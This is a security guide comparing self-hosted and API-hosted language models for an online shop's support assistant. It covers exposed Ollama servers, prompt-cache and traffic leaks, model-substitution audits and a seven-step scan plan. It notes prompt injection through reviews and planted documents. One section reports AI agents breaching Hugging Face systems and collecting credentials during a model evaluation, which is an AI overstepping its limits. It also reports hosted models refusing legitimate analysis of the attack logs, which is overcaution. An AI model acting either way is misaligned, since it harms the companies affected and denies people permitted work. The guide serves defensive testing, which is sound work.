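Counts of exposed Ollama servers range from under ten thousand to hundreds of thousands. The largest detailed survey is *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of Censys, which scans the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Rapid7, another security company, ran a much smaller scan on 10 November 2026. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes that scan in detail.

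| Source | Ollama servers | What the count includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | How many were online at the same time |
| LeakIX | 12,269 | Servers open without a login around February 2026 | Servers that had already gone offline |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,811 | Live servers from a sample of 9,999 search-engine entries | The other 374,589 entries |
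| Rapid7 | 7,675 | Open servers found on 10 November 2026 | Servers that were offline or hidden that day |

The length of the observation period explains much of the difference. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once, and about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. Many hosts were on home or telecom networks, where a machine's address can change, so a long survey may count the same machine more than once. The search engine that Liu and colleagues used keeps entries for nearly a year, and only about a fifth of their Ollama sample was still live. If that sample was representative, roughly 70,000 of the 384,588 entries were live servers.

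The search method also affects which servers a survey finds. Intruder began with public logs of website security certificates, which lead to servers with domain names but can miss those with only a numerical address. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% weren't necessarily all open to strangers, because some may have had a login page inside the application.

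These surveys don't include servers on private networks, so they can't show what share of self-hosted models is exposed. But they indicate that open servers are common enough for attackers to search for them systematically.

### Signs that strangers have been inside

Rapid7 looked for evidence that someone other than the owner had already used the servers. An Ollama server lists the names of the models added to it, and anyone with access can read that list. Rapid7 found suspicious entries on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%).

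On 3,091 servers, the list contained marker names that intruders seem to use to record which servers accept their commands. On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address. On 55, the list included encoded paths to sensitive files, such as password files and cloud credentials, which shows what the intruders wanted but not whether they got it. The technique resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running.

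The true share of servers with unwanted visitors could be higher, because an intruder can delete an entry and someone who only sends prompts never creates one. But some entries may be harmless. Rapid7 counted models with names such as "gpt-4o", which were probably small models under a false name, but an owner could have renamed a model for compatibility with other software. An operator who finds an unfamiliar entry should first ask colleagues about it. If nobody can explain it, Rapid7 advises treating the server as compromised, since deleting the model wouldn't undo anything else the intruder had done.

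### Theft of computing power

Many intruders want the hardware more than the data. IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) describes automated scans that prompt servers for the number of states in the United States. An answer confirms that a model is running and can help identify it, because models handle the question differently. Didier Stevens of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, thinks the aim is to find open models, "not necessarily to exploit them, but to use them".

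Pillar Security, as reported by The Hacker News (2026), described a scheme in which attackers find exposed Ollama and vLLM servers, check that they work and sell access to them. Buyers can generate spam or phishing messages without a provider's abuse team watching, and any investigation may lead first to the server's owner.

The harm to the owner depends on how the server is set up. If the shop owns one machine, strangers use its electricity and make customers wait longer. If the shop rents machines and automatically adds more when demand rises, it pays for any machines added to handle the strangers' requests. One extra machine at €3 an hour would cost €2,160 over a 30-day month.

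An open Ollama server can also let strangers run up charges for its owner in Ollama's cloud. Rapid7 found that 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs there. If the owner of such a server had signed in to an Ollama account on it, strangers could use that account through the server. Rapid7 didn't test this, so the number of owners actually at risk is unknown.

### Why tool access makes a compromise worse

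SentinelLABS found that more than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calls, and it considers tool access on an open server the most severe risk in its survey. Advertised support means that the model and server can produce tool calls, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the owner has connected any tools.

With the shop's refund tool, the serving engine only generates a refund request, and the shop's application determines whether the refund goes through. A stranger who sends a prompt directly to the engine gets the text of a refund request, but no money moves. If he instead replaces the model that the application uses, his version can request refunds during real customers' conversations. The application may carry out those requests because it is built to act on requests from the shop's own model. A refund limit in the application's code would still apply.

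The danger is more immediate when the server runs tools itself. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that takes Python code from the model and runs it in a container, a partly isolated environment. The container has network access by default, so a hostile prompt could lead the model to write code that attacks other machines on the network.

Platforms for building agents can expose even more. Intruder found over 90 open instances in government, marketing, finance and other sectors, where a visitor could change the agents' instructions and redirect their data. One instance hid its stored passwords but let visitors use the tools that relied on them, so an attacker could read the data those passwords protected without stealing them.

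### Does an internal network remove these risks?

A private network stops the mass scans described above, and vLLM's developers recommend one because the traffic between vLLM's machines has no encryption or authentication. Operators often assume that an internal network makes a serving engine safe, but outsiders can still send it some data because the shop's public assistant has to pass customers' messages to the engine.

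| Weakness | Can an outsider still exploit it if the engine is on a private network? |
|---|---|
| A route that needs no key | No, unless the application or proxy forwards requests to that route |
| A malformed GGUF upload | No, if customers can't upload models |
| Costly requests | Yes, if the application doesn't limit them |
| SSRF through an image address | Yes, if the application passes on addresses that customers supply |
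| Hostile code in a code-running tool | Yes, if a customer's message or a retrieved document can influence the code |

The private network also doesn't protect the engine from people and machines already on it, such as a dishonest employee or an infected laptop. An insider may need very little access. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many models. The flaw let anyone with a valid key run commands on the gateway's server, even if the key had very limited rights. CISA confirmed in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting it. Researchers found that a separate flaw in Starlette could remove the need for a key.

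Check Point, a security company, found another LiteLLM flaw that let users with read-only access take over the gateway. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, version 1.83.9 fixes it. If a company gives all its employees LiteLLM accounts on an unpatched internal server, an attacker might need only one stolen password to take control.

A network may also be less private than its operator believes. Intruder found agent platforms on the public internet that their owners clearly thought were internal. Docker, often used to run Ollama in a container, can cause this mistake. Cornelißen explains that Ollama's example Docker command makes the port reachable from other machines, and that blocking the port in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, has no effect because Docker routes traffic around it. The operator can avoid this by configuring Docker to accept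 connections only from the same machine.

A private network therefore removes the easiest attacks but works best with authentication and regular updates. Restricting outgoing connections also helps. If the shop's server can connect only to approved model sites, an intruder can't use Ollama's upload function to send leaked memory to his own server.

### What an infrastructure scan can find

An infrastructure scanner first finds which machines and ports respond, then identifies the software from details such as its web pages or reported version. It compares the version with a database of known flaws and may send a harmless request to check for a particular flaw.

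The testing company Pentest-Tools.com offers two such checks for vLLM. One, *vLLM OpenAI-Compatible API*, is for servers that accept requests without authentication. The other, *vLLM 0.8.3*, covers CVE-2026-22778, an information disclosure flaw in versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0.

The shop should run the scan from both outside and inside its network. Suppose the outside scan finds one open port, for the shop's website, and the inside scan finds four more, including Ollama's. Internet users can't connect to Ollama directly, but an infected laptop on the network could reach all five ports. A service that doesn't respond from outside may still be available through another address or a tunnel that an employee set up, so the scan has to cover those too.

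A scanner that relies on version numbers can report a flaw that has already been fixed, because companies that maintain software for businesses often add security fixes to older versions without changing the main version number. Red Hat issued its own updates for the vLLM key flaw, so a scanner that looks only for version 0.22.0 could wrongly report a fixed Red Hat system as vulnerable. Testing for the flaw directly or checking Red Hat's update records can show whether the system is still vulnerable.

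A scan for known flaws also can't find one that nobody has reported. Before X41's audit, a scanner would have had no entry for the vLLM key flaw and would have reported the affected servers as protected. This is a reason to keep the engine behind a proxy and a firewall even when a scan finds nothing.

### Patching behind an API

The provider of an API-served model updates the serving engine, so its customers don't have to. This is a substantial advantage for a small company with no security staff. The provider can also fix a flaw on all its servers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, while each self-hoster has to learn about the update and install it.

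The customer usually can't verify that the provider has done this. The API doesn't normally reveal which engine or version is running, and the provider's terms may forbid scanning its servers. If a flaw like the Ollama memory leak affected a hosted engine, the customer might never learn whether her prompts had been in the exposed memory. She can ask for independent audit reports and a contractual duty to report breaches. These give her evidence about the provider's procedures but don't prove that a particular server has been fixed for a given flaw.

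A provider may also decide that a reported weakness isn't a defect. In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told Amazon that Amazon's hosted tool for running agents' code could send data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, even in a mode that was supposed to block network access. Amazon said this was intended and advised customers to use a different mode if they needed full isolation. Customers who kept the original setting remained exposed, even though Amazon ran the service.

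Customers who use a model through an API may still run some serving software themselves. Many run LiteLLM, a gateway that manages their accounts with several providers and holds the API keys for all of them. They need to update and scan it just as a self-hoster would.

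## Risks that come with a hosted API

An organisation that uses a model through a hosted API has to trust the provider. The provider can see the online shop's whole prompt, including retrieved passages and order details. The shop also has few ways to check which model answered or how many tokens the answer used.

### How long providers keep prompts

Providers temporarily store prompts and answers to check for misuse. OpenAI keeps them in its monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but keeps uploaded files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company also deletes API data within 30 days, but it can keep content that its classifiers flag for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Google stores Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*.

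Suppose the shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and retrieves five passages for each. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days, they would contain about 1.5 million copies of passages at any time. If a faulty permission check lets the search retrieve supplier prices, those prices end up in the logs even if the model never repeats them to a customer.

A provider may keep API data for monitoring without training on it. OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow it to use content from its free services to improve its products. In an earlier version of the terms (2024), Google excluded paid services from this use and told customers not to submit confidential information to the free ones. If a developer tests the shop's assistant with real orders on a free account, Google could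 therefore use that data to improve its products, which a paid account would prevent.

Some business customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't log their content, but the arrangement has limits. OpenAI has to approve the customer, keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse material, and reserves the right to withdraw the option for particular models. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026, even for many customers with zero-retention agreements, arguing that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic later announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud, and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system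 is ready.

When a customer buys a model through a cloud marketplace, another company may also receive their data. Google requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 on its cloud to share their prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Extra features can also have their own data retention rules. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, if an application uses Google Search to support its answers, Google stores the search queries for up to three days, and the customer can't turn this off.

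### What it means to get the model you paid for

Zhou and colleagues call this property service integrity and define it with two conditions. Let *M\** be the model in the contract and *S* whatever actually answers the requests. For every input *x*:

D(*S*(*x*), *M\**(*x*)) ≤ ε  and  c(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

In the first condition, *S*(*x*) and *M\**(*x*) are the probabilities of every possible complete reply, including any hidden reasoning. D measures how far apart the two are, and ε allows for harmless numerical differences between machines. A provider breaks this condition if it secretly uses a cheaper model or reduces the numerical precision too far. In the second condition, τ(*x*) is the number of tokens the service actually used, π is the published price formula and c is the amount billed.

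A tester can't tell from a single reply whether the provider has substituted a different model or overstated the bill. Two different models might both tell a customer that she can return her headphones within 30 days, so detecting a substitution requires comparing many replies. The bill is even harder to check because providers charge for the hidden tokens that reasoning models generate, which Zhou and colleagues say often outnumber the answer's tokens by more than ten to one. Suppose an answer has 300 visible tokens and 3,000 hidden ones, at $50 per million. The correct charge is 16.5 cents. If the provider overstates the hidden tokens by 20%, the charge rises to 19.5 cents, and the tester can't detect the increase from the answer.

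### Detecting a substituted model

If a model's weights are public, a tester can run a reference copy and compare its replies with the API's. The mid-2024 audit of Llama endpoints did this by collecting about ten replies per prompt from each source and measuring how much the two sets differed. According to Zhou and colleagues, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%, so it would have missed a typical distortion about a quarter of the time.

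Honest hosts also choose their own settings, so a difference between a hosted model and its published version doesn't prove dishonesty. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, examined endpoints that serve two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Ten of the endpoints used roughly 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the customer's temperature setting.

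The study's audit tries to separate such differences from substitution, including cases where the host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The tester first runs the claimed model on each returned reply and calculates how surprising the text is:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives to token *t*, *H*ₜ is its expected value at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. A host's unusual settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the tester finds the temperature that brings them closest to zero overall. Replies from a different model often still stand out after this adjustment, so the tester counts the replies that score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold set using many honest configurations.

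On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. The researchers also mixed real replies from cheaper models into simulated audits of 200 requests. When 10% of the replies were substituted, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. The other three involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same size. In one of those, the audit detected nothing even with 400 requests. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so customers of open-weight models can afford to repeat it.

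Two older tests detected none of the 10% mixtures when the researchers required them to tolerate the same honest settings. One was adapted from the method in the Llama audit. The other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which also covers larger changes, such as replacing the model completely. The older tests may still be useful for those. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those, so an audit should use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

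Nobody outside the provider has a reference copy of a closed model, but a customer can compare a reseller's version with the official API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, made this comparison for unofficial resellers that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 in regions where the developers don't sell them. They tested 24 endpoints at three resellers with a method that identifies models from their answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37% through the resellers.

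The resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's score to nearly double it. A scan through such a reseller could make the official model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The failure rate doesn't apply to authorised cloud platforms or to open routing services such as OpenRouter, because the study excluded both.

### Updates that make an old scan invalid

A provider can also legitimately change a model while keeping the name customers use to request it. If the shop scanned its assistant in March and the provider replaced the model in April, the March results describe a model the shop no longer uses. The new version might be safer overall but still follow an instruction in a product review that the old one ignored.

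Customers can reduce this risk by pinning a version, or requesting a specific release. OpenAI's list of supported models includes identifiers with release dates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but an undated identifier for GPT-6 Astra. Customers who use an undated identifier should ask whether the model behind it can change.

Pinning a model version stops the provider from switching the application to a new release, if the provider keeps its promise. The filters, the serving engine and any hidden system prompt may still change, and any of these changes can affect a scan. When the provider retires the pinned version, the customer has to move to another one and scan again.

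Some products send certain requests to a second model by design. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that Anthropic can block a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions, but a scan made up of malware requests would probably trigger it far more often. Much of the resulting score could then describe Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

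Customers could detect model updates more easily if APIs returned detailed log-probabilities. Zhou and colleagues describe research that used them to identify updates. But other researchers used the same kind of output to recover part of the weights of OpenAI's production models for less than $20. Providers then restricted this output to protect their models from theft, which also made the models harder for customers to check.

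### Leaks through the prompt cache

Customers who share a hosted serving engine may also share its cache, so a prompt that starts with the same text as another customer's gets a faster answer. An attacker can guess the beginning of another customer's prompt, measure the response time and extend the guess one token at a time. A customer's system prompt is an obvious target because it comes at the start of every prompt that customer sends.

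In late 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers for prompt caching and detected it at eight. Seven of the eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache between customers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation.

Fahey found that an intermediary could undo this protection. OpenRouter normally sends its users' requests to a provider under OpenRouter's own account, so the provider sees them all as coming from one customer. In November and December 2025, Fahey played both victim and attacker at three providers, using random prompts of 4,096 tokens. The attacker's prompt matched the first 95% of the victim's.

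| Provider | Separate accounts, direct | Separate OpenRouter users | OpenRouter users with their own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cache hits reported in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cache hits reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |

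This exposure was documented on a live service, but the attacker already knew what text to look for. Fahey did not recover a stranger's prompt, which would take many more guesses. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but by the time the paper appeared it had not responded to Fahey's later invitation to review the code. Customers can avoid the problem by connecting their own provider key to OpenRouter or by using the provider directly.

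A self-hosted server can have the same leak if people who shouldn't see each other's prompts share its cache. Zhou and colleagues cite an attack called PromptPeek that reconstructed other users' prompts on engines such as vLLM and SGLang. The operator can give each group its own cache, but the server then repeats more work. SafeKV, a proposed compromise, shares only text that a classifier labels harmless. It blocked more than 94% of timing attacks on average and processed up to 2.66 times as many requests as a separate cache for each user. The tests didn't include attackers who adapt to the classifier.

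### What encrypted traffic reveals

Someone who watches the network can learn about a conversation without decrypting it. Many chat services stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because each encrypted packet is the size of its text plus a small constant. Zhou and colleagues cite an early attack on assistants that sent one token per packet. The attack used packet lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses and infer the topic of 55%.

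In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used packet sizes and timing to recognise the topic of a question. They asked 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For 17 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

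McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm. Their sample is too small to establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.026%. At that rate, an observer who found a tenth of the target conversations would get about 26 false alarms for every correct result. The leak is real, but nobody has shown that the attack is this precise on ordinary traffic.

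Providers can add random padding, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. Each measure weakened the attack in McDonald and Bar Or's tests, but none stopped it. Some providers have introduced such measures since the researchers reported the problem. Self-hosting doesn't help if the shop's own assistant streams answers to customers over the internet, since someone on the same café network can still see the packets. Sending each answer in one piece would hide most of the pattern but make customers wait longer for the first words.

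### Stolen keys, outages and refused work

An API key is a password that an application sends with every request, and anyone who copies it can use the model at the owner's expense. Forrester lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, so a thief who generates 200 million tokens over a weekend would cost the owner $10,000. The provider may also suspend the owner's account because of the thief's prompts. The owner can reduce these risks by giving each application a separate key with a spending limit and keeping keys out of code that runs in customers' browsers.

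A hosted model can also become unavailable. A provider that promises 99.9% availability can still be offline for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A provider can withdraw a product, as OpenAI did with its Videos API in September 2026. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote their paper. Self-hosted servers break down too, and a small team may take longer to repair them. If the shop keeps a backup model, it should scan that one as well, because customers will talk to it during an outage.

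Provider safeguards can interrupt legitimate work even when the service is running. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to enter part of Hugging Face's production systems and then collected cloud credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI agents carried out the attack and advises users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had arisen during an evaluation of its models.

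Hugging Face first tried to analyse logs of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder using frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the logs, which referred to stolen credentials, didn't have to leave its systems.

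Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, so it benefits from an account in which one succeeds. But its explanation for the refusals is plausible, because the same commands could come from an attacker or from someone investigating the attack. The company also says the case isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends choosing and checking a self-hosted model before an incident, which even an organisation that normally uses hosted models could do if it has the hardware.

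### Protections that need the provider's help

Several technologies could let customers rely less on the provider's assurances. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware protections against providers and found that customers can't adopt any of them on their own.

Eight of the protections are protocols that let a model process a prompt without revealing it to the provider. They are extremely slow. Researchers have tried two of them on models with at least 7 billion parameters. One of those two needs about five minutes per token, so a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. Another protection, zkLLM, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave an answer, but each proof can take nearly 15 minutes.

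The remaining option, confidential computing, is much more practical. The processor isolates the model and the prompt from the machine's operator and signs a report of the software it is running. On NVIDIA's Hopper chips, this slows most requests by less than 7%. But the provider has to turn it on and let the customer check the report, so a customer should ask for both before signing a contract.

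The review covers 20 defences against providers, six of which customers can use without help. One is the comparison test from the Llama audit. The other five change the prompt or keep part of it on the customer's machine. These five protect names better than meaning. For example, replacing a shopper's name wouldn't hide that she had asked about returning a pregnancy test.

### What customers may test

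A customer needs permission to scan a hosted model. Google's 2024 terms for the Gemini API forbid attempts to extract the model or bypass the API's safety features, and a jailbreak scan tries to bypass them. The clause makes no exception for customers who test their own applications, so they should get written permission that covers the dates, accounts and types of attack. The terms also allow Google to limit the number of requests.

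A scan can also look like a real attack. Anthropic says it searches for attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, and many scanners do the same thing. Google employees may review suspicious prompts sent to its cloud platform, and Google can suspend customers for repeated or severe abuse. With the provider's agreement, the shop should scan from a separate account so that a suspension doesn't take its live assistant offline. It should also use invented customers and orders in the test prompts, because the provider may keep flagged content for years.

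After the first full scan, rerunning a smaller fixed set of prompts can show whether the service has changed. The shop should save the complete replies along with the model's identifier and settings. Zhou and colleagues note that customers of a closed model can compare the API only with its own past output, so the test can reveal a change but can't show that the model first served was the one in the contract.

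Counting failures alone is a weak way to detect a model change. Suppose the original model fails on 2% of hostile prompts and a substitute fails on 20%. If the provider sends a tenth of requests to the substitute, the overall failure rate is only 3.8%. A test of 200 prompts would then produce about eight failures on average instead of four, a difference that chance could explain. Also comparing the wording and length of replies to ordinary questions would reveal more.

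Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a weekly comparison wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, the shop can expect two or three false alarms a year. It should repeat the comparison after an alarm and, if the difference remains, scan the whole application again, including the refund tool and the knowledge base.

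## What to scan when self-hosting

Suppose the online shop moves its support assistant from a closed model's API to its own server. It downloads an open-weight model, quantises it to 4 bits and runs it on vLLM. The knowledge base and the refund tool, whose code enforces a €100 limit, stay the same. Some of the shop's existing scan results will still be valid, but others describe a model and a provider it no longer uses. The shop also has to scan model files and a serving engine for the first time.

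### Seven steps

| Step | What to scan | Can find | Cannot find | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inventory and provenance | Every model, program, data source and tool, with its origin and version | Unofficial copies, forgotten test servers | Whether an item from a genuine source is safe | Any addition or change of supplier |
| 2. File scan | Weights, adapters, chat template and custom code, before loading | Code that runs on loading, an altered template | A backdoor in the weights | Any new or converted file |
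| 3. Infrastructure scan | Containers, drivers, vLLM, its libraries and the network | Known flaws, open ports, routes that need no key | Unsafe answers, flaws nobody has reported | An update, a new setting or a newly published flaw |
| 4. Model-level scan | The 4-bit model on vLLM, without the application | Weak refusals, damage from quantisation | Misuse of tools and documents | New weights, precision, template or reasoning setting |
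| 5. Application-level scan | The whole assistant with its live settings | Successful injections, unjustified refunds | Attacks unlike those in the test set | A new model, system prompt, guardrail, tool or permission |
| 6. Knowledge-base and permission tests | The index, the search and the accounts that use them | Leaked documents, planted text that reaches the prompt | Errors in approved documents that nobody has checked | A new document source, embedding model or access rule |
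| 7. Monitoring and repeat tests | The live assistant and a fixed set of saved tests | Changed behaviour, new attacks, unusual use | Attacks that leave no trace in the logs | Every incident, which should add a test |

The file scan comes before loading because a malicious file can run its code as soon as the server opens it. The infrastructure scan comes before the behavioural scans because a stranger who can reach an open vLLM route might replace the model during a test. Updating vLLM after the behavioural scans could also change the model's replies, and the shop would have to repeat the tests.

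The shop can change this order to save time. The permission tests don't need the new model, so they can start on the first day. If the shop is still choosing between several models, it can run a short behavioural scan of each on a rented machine and reject the weakest before it secures a server. The final model-level scan still has to use the 4-bit version on the shop's own vLLM server.

### Before the first prompt

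OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, recommends starting with a list of every AI system in use. Its *AI Red Teaming* advises rating each system by its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data and its potential impact. With its refund tool and access to customers' orders, the shop's assistant would rate well above a program that drafts product descriptions.

The shop's inventory should list the embedding model, the program that quantised the weights, any guard model, and who can change each one. It should also include anything left over from the shop's old API setup. If the shop forgets to cancel its old API key, a thief could still use it to run up charges on an account that nobody watches any more.

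*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and six partner agencies, tells operators to inspect a downloaded model in a secure development zone before running it in their normal business environment. For the shop, this zone could be an isolated machine with no passwords or customer data. The agencies also recommend keeping a hash and an encrypted copy of each release where nobody can tamper with them, so that the operator can return to the last good version.

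For the server, the NSA recommends using hardened containers or virtual machines, setting firewalls to allow only approved connections, and promptly installing updates from hardware makers. A scan of the shop's vLLM container could find nothing wrong even if the graphics driver is outdated, because a container normally relies on the driver of the machine it runs on. The shop should scan both the container and the machine, then try every vLLM route with and without a key from inside and outside its network.

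### Testing the assistant's behaviour

If the shop keeps its old account open for a few weeks, it can, with the provider's permission, send the same attacks to the old and new assistants. It should also run the model-level scan on both the full-precision weights and the 4-bit version. Suppose the old assistant fails 1% of the tests and the new one fails 4%. If the 4-bit version also fails far more often than the full-precision one, less aggressive quantisation may fix much of the problem. If both versions fail equally often, the shop should look at the choice of model or the loss of the provider's filters.

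For the application-level scan, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends sending attacks through the interface customers use, so that the attacks pass through the real filters. The model version, system prompt, tools and permissions should match the live system. The tester should also run single-prompt and multi-turn attacks separately, because a model that resists the first message may fail by the tenth.

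The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing tool calls without the model. The shop's tester can send requests straight to the refund service: one for €101, one for another customer's order and one for an order the shop has already refunded. If the service accepts any of them, the shop's code has a bug, regardless of what the model does. She should first confirm that a legitimate €50 refund works, since a service that rejects everything would also pass these tests.

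If employees approve some refunds, she can test the employees too. A flood of routine requests or a message marked urgent may lead an employee to approve a bad refund they would otherwise have caught.

The knowledge base needs tests with marked records, planted instructions and false facts, as described earlier. The OWASP AI Exchange adds a test that assumes an attacker has copied the vector database. The tester tries to reconstruct the original text from the stored vectors alone, which shows whether the shop has to protect the vectors as carefully as the documents. The data also needs protection from tampering. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that US and allied agencies made this point in a separate 2025 information sheet on data used to train and operate AI systems.

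All these tests should run in a copy of the system with invented customers and a dummy payment service that records refunds without paying them. The copy shouldn't be able to reach live databases or outside addresses. Any difference between the copy and the live system can hide faults. For example, a dummy payment service that rejects every refund above €100 would conceal a missing limit in the shop's own code. Before launch, the shop should compare the configurations of the two systems and repeat a few harmless checks on the live system.

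### What changes after the move

| Finding | After the move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' searches return supplier prices | Persists | The fault is in the search permissions, which the shop did not change |
| The refund tool pays twice for one order | Persists | The fault is in the tool's code |
| The provider stores prompts for 30 days | Disappears | The shop stops sending prompts, though the old ones remain until the provider deletes them |
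| The provider can change the model without notice | Disappears | The shop decides when to replace the weights |
| A model file might contain malicious code | Appears | The shop now loads the files itself |
| Some vLLM routes need no key | Appears | The shop now runs the serving engine |
| Nothing filters prompts unless the shop adds a guardrail | Appears | The provider's filters stayed on its servers |
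| The assistant obeys instructions hidden in reviews | Needs retesting | The weakness remains, but the success rate depends on the model and filters |
| Jailbreaks succeed, or the assistant refuses harmless questions | Needs retesting | The model, its precision and its filters have all changed |
| Attackers can run up the bill | Needs retesting | The same requests may now exhaust the server instead of the budget |

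The two findings that disappear will return if the shop keeps the old API as a backup for outages. If it still uses an embedding model through an API, that API's provider will keep receiving the documents and customers' questions.

The threat in the last row takes a different form because the shop no longer pays for each token. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which use complex queries or loops to drain an organisation's budget. On a self-hosted model, the same queries would cause delays, or higher rental costs if the shop adds machines on demand. The five agencies behind the guidance suggest sending token counts to security monitoring software, because a sudden rise can also be a sign of data theft. The shop can do this with vLLM by logging the length of each request and reply.

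### If a third party hosts the open weights

If the shop instead rented the same open-weight model from a hosting company, it couldn't do most of steps 2 and 3. Scanning a downloaded copy of the model files doesn't cover the copy the host loaded, and the shop can't inspect the host's containers, drivers or vLLM settings.

The NSA guidance offers little help here because it doesn't cover organisations that use AI systems deployed by others. In place of the missing scans, the shop can ask the host which weights, precision, chat template and engine version it runs, how quickly it installs security updates, and whether an independent auditor has checked this. The answers are weaker evidence than a scan, but a contract can at least make the host responsible for them.

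The shop can still run a model-level scan through the host's API, although the results will reflect any filters the host has added. It can also compare the API's replies with those of a reference copy, as in the *API-TAIL* audit. The application-level scan and the knowledge-base tests are the same as for a self-hosted model. The shop can monitor its own application but not the host's server.

In its report, the shop should list the host's files and server as untested. The OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings, which keeps a manager from mistaking an empty row for a pass.

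### Comparison with published guidance

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides testing into four areas: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and runtime behaviour. Implementation includes guardrails and retrieval, while runtime covers how people and other software use the output. The guide places infrastructure after the model, whereas the seven steps above put it first. This difference is smaller than it looks, because the guide also calls for provenance checks and malware scanning when an organisation acquires a model. OWASP expects teams to spread the work over time and doesn't require them to test the four areas in order.

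OWASP has since released a more practical manual, which OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* describes as an eight-phase methodology. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, lists the phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the ways into the system, exploitation, persistence and escalation, measuring impact, reporting, and remediation. Version 1.0 was open for public comment in July 2026.

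The shop could use these phases to organise simulated attacks within its application-level and knowledge-base tests, but it would still need the file scan and the search for known flaws in vLLM. The persistence phase is useful for testing assistants that remember customers between chats, because an instruction planted in a review could stay in that memory after the shop deletes the review. The manual also tells teams to turn each successful attack into a permanent test, which the shop can rerun after every change.

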